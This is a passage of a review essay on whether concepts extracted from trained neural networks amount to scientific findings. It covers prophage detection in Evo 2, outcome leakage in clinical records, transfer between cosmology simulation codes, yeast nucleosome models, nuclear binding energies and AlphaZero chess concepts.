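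The other control shuffled the letters within each fragment, which leaves only its overall composition, such as the share of G and C. Scores fell to between roughly 0 and 0.13, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that composition explains only a small part of the classifiers' performance. That is fair for the classifiers as trained, but it doesn't show that composition is uninformative, since they may fail on shuffled DNA because it is unlike their training data. Training a new classifier on shuffled fragments would show how well a classifier can perform using composition alone.

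The fragment test clustered phages that were at least 95% identical and kept each cluster on one side of the split. Phages that were 90% identical could still fall on opposite sides, so the test covers new phages but not necessarily new kinds of phage.

Whole genomes were harder for every model. Before filtering, the Evo 2 classifier wrongly flagged 4.4% of bacterial fragments in the controlled test and 12.5% in whole genomes. The controlled test had left out bacterial genomes with recognisable phage sequences, whereas whole genomes also contain decayed prophages and other mobile DNA that resembles phage DNA. The rarity of phage DNA in whole genomes can't explain the increase, because the rate covers only bacterial DNA.

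Some of the apparent false alarms may be real phages. Across all the models, Lindsey and colleagues found 305 regions that at least two models had flagged but the answer key did not list. They reviewed the genes in each by hand and judged 22 regions to be likely phages and 92 more to be possible phages. Most of the rest had only weak phage signals or were other kinds of mobile DNA. Gaps in the answer key lower a good detector's score, but here they could explain only some of the false alarms.

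Lindsey and colleagues offer two explanations for the feature's uneven performance. Evo 2's training data may have included too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or the model may spread the information about prophages over several features. The classifier's slightly higher score fits the second explanation, since the classifier could use all the activations. A third possibility is that the feature responds to mobile DNA in general. In the original discovery, it also activated on unannotated regions with integrases, enzymes that insert DNA into a genome and are found in both prophages and other mobile elements. A feature for mobile DNA would look like a prophage feature in genomes where most of the mobile DNA is phage.

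### Hospital records that reveal the outcome

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, give an example of leakage that reversed a conclusion. They studied FlatASCEND, a small model that takes a patient's record as a series of codes for test results, drugs and diagnoses, and predicts the next code. They trained TopK autoencoders with 3,072 features on its activations and averaged each feature over a patient's record. They then used a simple classifier to predict death from these averages, and compared it with classifiers that used the model's ordinary activations or only counts of the codes.

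The scores below give the chance of ranking a patient who died above one who survived. MIMIC-IV and eICU contain intensive care records, and INSPECT contains outpatient records.

| Records used | Autoencoder features | Ordinary activations | Code counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, full record | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU, full record | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
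| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT, full record | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| INSPECT, first year (deaths within three years) | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

With full records, the features outperform the other methods on every dataset. This doesn't show that the autoencoder isolated the clinical concepts that matter for survival, because the end of a full record often reveals the outcome. Doctors stop treatment or order comfort care when they expect a patient to die. With early records only, the features no longer perform best on any dataset. They do worse than counting codes on MIMIC-IV and INSPECT, and the difference on eICU is too small to separate the methods.

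The leak may also explain why the features did so well on full records. A feature that responds mainly to end-of-life events is zero for most survivors and positive for patients who died, so a simple classifier can use it easily. In the ordinary activations, the same signal is mixed with everything else in the record. Sainsbury and colleagues excluded the code for death from the counts but do not mention removing it from the records given to FlatASCEND. If it stayed in, some features could have responded to the code itself.

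Repeating the analysis had not exposed the problem, because all four datasets had the same kind of leak and the features' advantage on full records appeared in each. The advantage also grew when the researchers allowed more active features, which they took as evidence that it was not an artefact of the sparsity setting. But more active features also give a classifier more ways to pick up the leak.

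Shortening the record removes leakage but also leaves less information about the patient. Dropping only the last two days of each record would help to separate these effects. A 48-hour window also does not remove all leakage. If a patient dies after 30 hours, the window covers the whole stay, and Sainsbury and colleagues do not mention excluding such patients.

Sainsbury and colleagues also retrained the autoencoder, and on INSPECT only 21% of the features in the layer they used recurred across three seeds. The most predictive single feature on MIMIC-IV responded to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, together with a high white blood cell count. This makes clinical sense, but they advise against treating any individual feature as a robust biomarker.

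The eICU result also does not test whether a feature carries over to new hospitals. FlatASCEND had not been trained on eICU, which covers 208 hospitals, but the researchers trained a new autoencoder and classifier on the eICU records. To test the troponin feature, they would have to run the MIMIC-IV autoencoder on those records without retraining it and report how well the feature predicts death at each hospital.

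### From one simulated universe to another

Cosmologists can test networks under conditions that differ in known ways. The CAMELS project has simulated thousands of small universes with several computer codes. All the codes include gravity, but they differ in how they model supernovae and black holes, which are too small to simulate directly. Researchers train networks to infer Ωm, the share of a universe's energy that is matter, and σ8, which measures how clumpy the matter is. If a network works on simulations from one code but fails on those from another, it may have learned something about the code.

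In *Simulation-based inference from the Lyman-alpha forest 1D power spectrum with CAMELS*, Sinigaglia, Iglesias-Navarro and Viel (2026) trained networks on simulations of the pattern that hydrogen gas leaves in the light of distant quasars. The simulations came from two codes, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA.

| Trained on | Tested on | R² for Ωm | R² for σ8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IllustrisTNG | IllustrisTNG | 0.96 | 0.82 |
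| SIMBA | SIMBA | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| IllustrisTNG | SIMBA | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Both | Both | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The network carried over fairly well for Ωm but not for σ8. Its σ8 predictions had an R² of only 0.01, but their correlation with the true values was 0.68, which suggests that it had learned something general about σ8. Part of the error was a consistent overestimate of about 9%. The network's stated uncertainties were also too small to indicate how large the errors were. These problems remained after the researchers corrected for a known difference between the codes in how much light the gas lets through.

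Training on both codes solved the problem for those two, but the model was then no longer tested on an unfamiliar code, and the real universe will differ from both.

Jo, Genel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models TNG, SIMBA, ASTRID, and EAGLE*, trained a network on hydrogen maps from two simulation codes, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, and tested it on maps from the other two, ASTRID and EAGLE. Errors were 4% to 5% on the training codes and 13% to 20% on the new ones. A classifier that used the network's internal variables to identify which code had produced a map scored 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5. The variables therefore contained a signature of the code, much like the hospital signatures that the Robustness Index measures in pathology models.

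Jo and colleagues then trained a network to hide the signature. A second network was trained to identify the code from the first network's internal variables, and training penalized the first whenever the second succeeded. The classifier's score fell to 0.53, and errors on the new codes fell too. But the improvement was much smaller when they averaged over many retrained networks.

| New code and property | Reduction in error, selected networks | Reduction in error, average over retrained networks |
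|---|---|---|
| Astrid, Ωm | 23% | 10% |
| EAGLE, Ωm | 11% | None (error rose by 6%) |
| Astrid, σ8 | 47% | 12% |
| EAGLE, σ8 | 29% | 7% |

All four average changes are smaller than the typical variation between retrained networks. The systematic error in σ8 improved more reliably, falling by more than three quarters on both new codes. The trade-off was that the network's σ8 errors on the codes it had trained on rose from under 5% to over 7%. Some of the information that identified the code had evidently been useful for σ8 as well.

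Some results do carry over. *A universal equation to predict Ωm from halo and galaxy catalogues* (Shao, 2023) describes a network that infers Ωm from the positions and speeds of dark matter clumps. The network and the equations that symbolic regression extracted from it both worked on six simulation codes, with an error of about 6%. The equations also carried over to galaxies from five codes that model gas and stars differently, though not entirely unchanged, because they needed one adjustable number. These results are plausibly better than those for hydrogen maps because positions and speeds depend largely on gravity, which the codes treat alike, whereas hydrogen maps depend more on processes that the codes treat differently.

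### Real regularities with a limited range

A concept can fail on new data and still be true where researchers found it. In most organisms, the DNA triplet TGA marks the end of a protein, but in *Mycoplasma* bacteria it codes for an amino acid. A feature that used TGA to find the ends of proteins would fail on *Mycoplasma*, yet it would reflect real biology in most other species. Most regularities in biology have exceptions, and Kepler's ellipses also hold only within a limited range.

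This is a good objection to treating every failure as proof of an artefact. But it can also excuse any failure, so researchers need evidence for it. A shortcut, a local regularity and a weak detector predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Same species, new laboratory | New species, same laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is a shortcut based on how the laboratory works | It fails | It still works |
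| The regularity is real but holds only in some species | It still works | It fails, and other measurements confirm that the regularity is absent |
| The regularity holds in both species, but the feature detects it poorly in one | It still works | It fails, although other measurements find the regularity |

Researchers can make this comparison only if the same species appear in data from several laboratories. If each species comes from a different laboratory, no analysis of those data can distinguish between the explanations.

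The evidence suggests that f/19746 is a weak detector of prophages. The feature was noisy in genomes where experts had located prophages, so the problem is how it responds to them. It may still pick up a sequence pattern that only some phage families share. Sorting the results by phage family and bacterial species would help show whether it does.

A local regularity is also more convincing if researchers can predict where it fails. *Mycoplasma* reads TGA differently because it has a molecule that pairs the triplet with the amino acid tryptophan. A biologist could search other genomes for that molecule's gene and predict, before testing, that the TGA feature will fail in the genomes that have it. If the feature failed in exactly those genomes, the failures would support the concept.

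Sometimes a network fails on new data because the data fall outside the range it was trained on. Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026), in *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, took a network trained on IllustrisTNG galaxies and ran it on simulations from a new code. It failed to recover Ωm and σ8, mainly in simulations with more galaxies than any it had trained on. When the number of galaxies was within the training range, its error for Ωm was only 1.5 times its usual error. Users can count the galaxies before trusting the network, so this finding is more useful to them than a general warning that the network may fail on new simulations.

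Researchers often leave such limits out. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that many papers make claims about "language models" after studying models trained mostly on English. They cite the "Bender Rule", that researchers should name the languages they studied. In biology, the equivalent would be to name the species, laboratories and instruments.

The developers of Evo 2 described f/19746 as associated with prophages across prokaryotes, a group that includes archaea as well as bacteria. Lindsey and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower claim. In 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species in four phyla, regions where the feature was strongly active matched annotated prophages with a mean MCC of 0.636, though the match varied considerably between genomes. They tested no archaea, so it is still unknown whether the feature also marks archaeal viruses.

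## What further evidence has turned a network's concept into a scientific finding?

A concept that holds on new data can still be wrong about what causes the pattern. Stronger evidence comes from a test that could have contradicted the concept, ideally an experiment that nobody had run when researchers extracted the concept. Three studies, in genomics, nuclear physics and chess, differ in how much such evidence they have.

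| | Yeast DNA | Atomic nuclei | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers extracted | Sequences that position nucleosomes and mark boundaries between chromosome domains | A helix, and components that resemble terms of a known formula | Directions that separate AlphaZero's chosen plans from the plans it rejected |
| What they tried to exclude | The sequence preference of a cutting enzyme | Wave patterns that the analysis itself can create | Ideas that a weaker network could not learn, or that human games already contained |
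| Evidence from outside the network | Maps of chromosome contacts and three edited yeast strains | Agreement with existing theory | Puzzle scores of four grandmasters |
| What remains unproved | That the boundary sequences cause the folding | That the network contains physics nobody knew | That learning the concepts raised the scores |

### Nucleosomes and a biased enzyme

In yeast, as in humans, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, each of which holds about 150 bases. Biologists map them with MNase-seq, in which the enzyme MNase digests the exposed DNA and the surviving fragments show where the nucleosomes were. But MNase cuts more readily at some sequences, especially those rich in A and T. A network trained to predict the results from DNA sequence therefore learns about the enzyme as well as the nucleosomes.

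McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026), in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, separated the two with a method called PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution). PISA computes a Shapley value for each input base at each position in the predicted profile, which is the share of the prediction at that position credited to that base. At each position, the shares add up to the difference between the prediction for the real sequence and the average prediction for shuffled copies.

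Older methods gave each base a single score for the whole profile, so effects in opposite directions could cancel out. In fruit flies, for example, a repeat of the letters CA makes DNA less accessible at the repeat and slightly more accessible on either side. In one well-studied stretch of fly DNA, the older scores did not show the repeat at all.

The correction relies on a difference between the enzyme and the nucleosomes. The enzyme's preference depends on the few bases around a cut, whereas a sequence that moves a nucleosome moves both of its ends. The procedure has seven steps:

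1. Train a network on yeast data to predict the left and right ends of the fragments separately.
2. Use PISA to compute how much each base contributes to each predicted left end and each predicted right end.
3. Shift one set of contributions by 179 bases, about the length of a fragment, so that the two ends of the same nucleosome line up.
4. Subtract one set from the other. Contributions to the nucleosome's position appear in both sets and cancel, which leaves the enzyme's preference.
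5. Discard whatever remains more than 13 bases from the cut, and add up the rest at each position. The result is a map of where the enzyme prefers to cut.
6. Train a second network to predict this map from the DNA sequence, then freeze its weights.
7. Train a third network on the original data, with its output added to that of the frozen one. It only has to learn what the enzyme's preference does not explain, so on its own it predicts the nucleosomes.

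Suppose a base near the left end of a nucleosome contributes 5 to the prediction for that end and 2 to the prediction for the right end. The procedure credits 2 to the nucleosome and the other 3 to the enzyme. Adding the outputs in the last step makes sense because the networks work with logarithms of probabilities:

ln P(observed cut) = ln P(cut from enzyme preference) + ln P(cut from nucleosome position)

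(McAnany and colleagues also let training rescale the enzyme term.)

Several checks suggest that the correction worked. Shifts of 174 to 184 bases gave similar results, and the network trained on the enzyme's preference had not learned any of the short motifs that regulatory proteins bind. Two existing correction methods left more of the bias, but that comparison somewhat favours the new method because it measures contributions close to the cuts, which are what the new method removes.

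A bias that affects whole fragments could survive the correction. For example, the copying step before sequencing can favour fragments with a certain share of G and C. This bias would affect both ends of a fragment equally, so the subtraction would cancel it, and the final network would treat it as a property of nucleosomes.

### From motifs to chromosome boundaries

After the correction, the sequences most important to the network were recognisable. They included runs of the letter A and the binding motifs of Abf1 and Reb1, proteins that biologists already knew position nucleosomes. Before the correction, a motif search had returned these mixed with many that reflected the enzyme.

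McAnany and colleagues then looked for something less familiar. They inserted a nucleosome-positioning motif into the yeast sequence at one position after another and had the network predict the effect. Sometimes the predicted nucleosomes changed mainly on one side of the motif, as if something blocked its influence on the other. The researchers measured this as

lean = total change to the left − total change to the right

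A place where the lean switches from positive to negative is a possible barrier. They looked for switches using four motifs and two detection methods, making eight tests in all, and kept the 4,498 places that passed at least seven.

Yeast chromosomes fold into domains, stretches of DNA that touch themselves more often than they touch their neighbours. A technique called Micro-C maps these contacts. Although the network had received no Micro-C data, more than half of the predicted barriers lay within 100 bases of a domain boundary on a published Micro-C map.

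This is better evidence than another match with a list of motifs, but it is less independent than it looks. Barriers and boundaries both tend to lie near the starts of genes, so many would be close together even if the network had learned only where genes start. Micro-C also cuts DNA with MNase, whose preference for A and T could affect the published boundaries, and many of the barriers are runs of A. Repeating the comparison with chemical maps of nucleosomes, which don't rely on the enzyme, would address this second concern.

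McAnany and colleagues also argue that their barriers are more precise than the Micro-C boundaries, because Abf1 motifs cluster more tightly around the barriers (a spread of 16 bases compared with 34). This argument is partly circular, because they found the barriers with a network that relies on Abf1 motifs to place nucleosomes. The barriers should therefore lie close to those motifs whether or not the real boundaries do.

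The most direct evidence comes from edited yeast. The researchers chose the control region of a gene called PHO5, where a nucleosome covers a binding site, and used an algorithm to search for up to three mutations that the network predicted would uncover the site. In the chosen design, two of the mutations created a new Abf1 motif about 20 bases from the site. When the researchers made these changes in living yeast, the nucleosome moved off the site in the predicted direction, and its neighbours stayed largely in place. A second design also worked, but in a third the network wrongly predicted a stable nucleosome.

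The edited strains are good evidence because the network's predictions could have been wrong, and one was. The enzyme's preference is unlikely to explain the shift, since the edited and normal strains differ by only a few bases. However, biologists already knew that Abf1 positions nucleosomes, so the first design tested a known concept in a new place. Only the comparison with Micro-C supports the newer claim that combinations of motifs form the boundaries between domains. To test that claim, a biologist could delete the runs of A at a predicted boundary and check whether the two neighbouring domains merge.

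### A helix in nuclear physics

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, chose a subject where physicists already had good theories. An atomic nucleus consists of Z protons and N neutrons. Its binding energy, the energy needed to pull it apart completely, follows a formula from the 1930s fairly closely:

E = a_V A − a_S A^(2/3) − a_C (Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a_A (N − Z)²/A + δ

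Here A is the total number of particles, N + Z, and physicists fit the constants to measurements. The first term makes energy grow with the volume of the nucleus. The next three lower it because surface particles have fewer neighbours, protons repel one another, and unequal numbers of protons and neutrons are unfavourable. The last term, δ, depends on whether Z and N are even or odd, since particles of the same kind form pairs.

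The researchers trained small transformers on up to ten properties of 3,363 nuclei. Like the position bins in the orbit network, each value of Z and N had its own list of numbers, so the networks had to learn the order of the values. After training, principal component analysis showed the lists arranged in order along a helix, with even and odd numbers separated. In the last layer before the output, one component rose with the size of the nucleus, like the volume term, and another alternated between even and odd, like δ. A third looked like a staircase and resembled a correction from the shell model, a later theory in which nuclei are especially stable at "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons such as 50 and 82.

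Principal component analysis can produce waves from data that contain none, so the helix might have been an artefact of the analysis. Kitouni and colleagues addressed this by changing the helix and feeding the altered numbers back into the network. Stretching it raised or lowered the predicted energies overall, and widening it sharpened the curve that links energy to the balance of protons and neutrons. These effects are good evidence that the network uses the helix.

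This doesn't show that the helix has a counterpart in nuclei. The helix depends on a training setting called weight decay, which penalises large weights. When the researchers removed it, the numbers formed a continuous curve but not a helix for every random seed they tried, and the network was roughly as accurate on new nuclei. The helix also appeared, even more clearly, in a network trained on the output of the old formula, so it cannot be a sign of physics that the formula leaves out.

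### Why agreement with a known theory is a weak test

Physicists fitted the old formula to measured binding energies, and the network learned from such measurements too. Any network that predicts binding energies well needs some quantity that grows with the size of the nucleus, so finding one that resembles the volume term was almost inevitable. The staircase is more informative because nobody gave the network the magic numbers, but their effect is plainly visible in the data as differences between the measurements and the old formula.

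The researchers also knew which terms to look for, since they compared each component with a list of known terms and showed the best matches. As with the Swiss-Prot labels for proteins, these matches give no reason to trust a component that matches no known term. A new prediction is a harder test because theories that fit all the existing measurements can give different predictions for a nucleus nobody has measured.

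Kitouni and colleagues did extract something new, a formula that symbolic regression found from two components of the last layer:

E = a₁(−0.09 + 10⁻⁶Z²)[A + 2.5 sin(0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z)] + a₂ 0.97^N + b

With a₁ = −88,063, a₂ = −171,331 and b = 95,815, the new formula has a typical error of about 4,600 keV (thousand electronvolts), compared with 8,000 for the old formula on the same data. The researchers acknowledge that the new formula is harder to interpret.

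The new formula also fails badly outside the range of known nuclei. With these constants, every extra neutron adds at least 4,500 keV of binding energy, so an oxygen nucleus could hold a thousand neutrons, whereas real oxygen cannot hold more than 16. The old formula does set a limit, because its fourth term grows with the difference between the numbers of protons and neutrons. Kitouni and colleagues hope that interpretable corrections will help physicists understand nuclei that laboratories cannot make, such as those in extreme environments like neutron stars, but the old formula is a better guide to such nuclei, even though it is less accurate for known ones.

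A fair test would be to publish predicted binding energies for nuclei that nobody has measured and wait for the measurements. Until someone does this, the study shows only that the method can recover known physics.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many familiar human concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts and tried to teach them to people.

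Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the continuation it preferred with those along inferior ones, and looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(inferior)

at every step, where z is the list of activations. They reversed the inequality for plans whose purpose is to prevent something. To favour advanced ideas, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

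The researchers then applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For the concepts that passed, it improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they checked whether activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept's direction better than activations from human games could. This eliminated 27.1% of the rest. The novelty filter detects what is unusual in human games, but people may know an idea that they seldom play.

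Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
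|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The total score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three, and the changes add up to 11 puzzles. No set of whole-number changes that fits these counts and this total has a standard error below about 0.3. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, not seven. This is still some evidence of improvement, but weaker than reported.

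The reason for the improvement is less clear. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising moves, a player may simply start to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players this experienced. A control group could have settled the question, but the grandmasters had none. The experiment with student networks did include a control, which was training on random positions.

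In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to another square, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king so much that White could later give up the queen and still stand better. Without the advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's bishop move "clever". Players can check that the sacrifice depends on the pawn's advance by working through the moves, without relying on any direction in the network.

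Chess also avoids the first link in the chain from the world to a scientific claim. AlphaZero learned from the game itself, not from measurements of it, so no laboratory, scanner or enzyme could have left a pattern in its data. Although the rules of chess settle who has won, the study counted a move as correct if AlphaZero would have played it, so the scores measure how well people learned to predict AlphaZero. AlphaZero is much stronger than they are, so its moves are probably better, but a separate chess program could check this. Another option is to have the players continue from such positions against strong opponents and count their wins.

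It is also unclear how much AlphaZero relies on the new concepts. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) treats checking whether a model uses a concept as a separate stage of extracting knowledge. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues strengthened directions for known strategic themes in the preprint of the chess study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and AlphaZero solved more puzzles on those themes. This supports the extraction method, but it tested themes that people had already labelled, not the new concepts.

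### Extract the explanation afterwards, or build it in?

In all three studies, researchers trained a network to predict well, or to win, and looked for concepts afterwards. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, argue that this is the wrong order, because a network trained only to predict may never acquire the explanation that researchers hope to extract. They cite the orbit experiments, in which a network predicted the motion of planets accurately without relying on Newton's law. Better extraction methods won't find the law if the network hasn't learned it.

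They propose "mechanistic world models", which would learn three things together: the variables that describe a system, a library of reusable mechanisms, and the way the mechanisms apply to each system. For example, a mechanism for gravity might take the masses and positions of any two bodies. The same mechanism would serve for the sun and the Earth or for Jupiter and one of its moons, and only the bodies assigned to it would change. Training would minimise

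complexity of the variables and mechanisms + cost of poor reuse across systems + prediction errors

The best argument for this approach is that the data alone cannot single out one representation, a problem called underspecification. Every network therefore has assumptions built in, and researchers can only choose whether to make them deliberately. Weight decay produced a helix that Kitouni and colleagues had not planned. A researcher who rewards simple, reusable mechanisms at least knows which assumption produced the result. Mechanisms with separate parts also make it easier to predict what an intervention will do, and so to design an experiment.

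So far this is largely a plan. Posner and colleagues compare ten existing systems and find that none has all the properties they want. Many of the systems work only in simple or artificial settings. Posner and colleagues also accept that larger predictive networks might eventually acquire explanatory structure without special training.

A simple, reusable mechanism can still be wrong. Ancient astronomers used one mechanism, combinations of circles, to explain the motion of every planet. A system rewarded for reusing mechanisms might find the same explanation, and its clear structure would make the mistake more persuasive. Built-in structure makes a theory easier to read and test, but evidence for it still has to come from outside the model.

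Researchers who prefer extraction can accept most of this criticism, because they need the network only as a source of experiments worth doing, not as a container of the true mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues give mechanisms found in models this role. The Stowers Institute's summary of the PISA study, *A clearer view of what AI learns from DNA* (2026), also emphasises that interpreting a model can guide new experiments. Accurate networks already exist in many fields, and looking inside them takes little extra work. In the yeast study, two out of three designs behaved as predicted, which is a useful success rate even if the network doesn't correctly represent why nucleosomes move.

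Extraction can also make it easier to search for a formula. When Kitouni and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the network's components, they got considerably better formulas, for the same number of adjustable constants, than when they ran it directly on the nuclear data. The network had broken the problem into parts that were simpler to describe. But a formula found this way can fit well and still be wrong where it matters most, as the thousand-neutron oxygen nucleus shows.

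The yeast study suggests the two approaches work best together. McAnany and colleagues first trained an ordinary network and used extraction to discover how the enzyme's bias appeared in it. They then used that knowledge to design a second network, with one part for the enzyme and another for the nucleosomes. The motifs became clear only in the second network, which the researchers could not have trained without the bias map they had extracted from the first.

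The right balance also depends on how much time a false lead wastes. A yeast laboratory can edit a few strains and discard the ones that fail, so a method that is often wrong can still be useful. A wrong lead about a drug target can waste years, which justifies more work on the model beforehand. To compare the approaches fairly, researchers would have to train both kinds of model on the same data, record the models' predictions before testing them, and count how many hold up in the same number of experiments.
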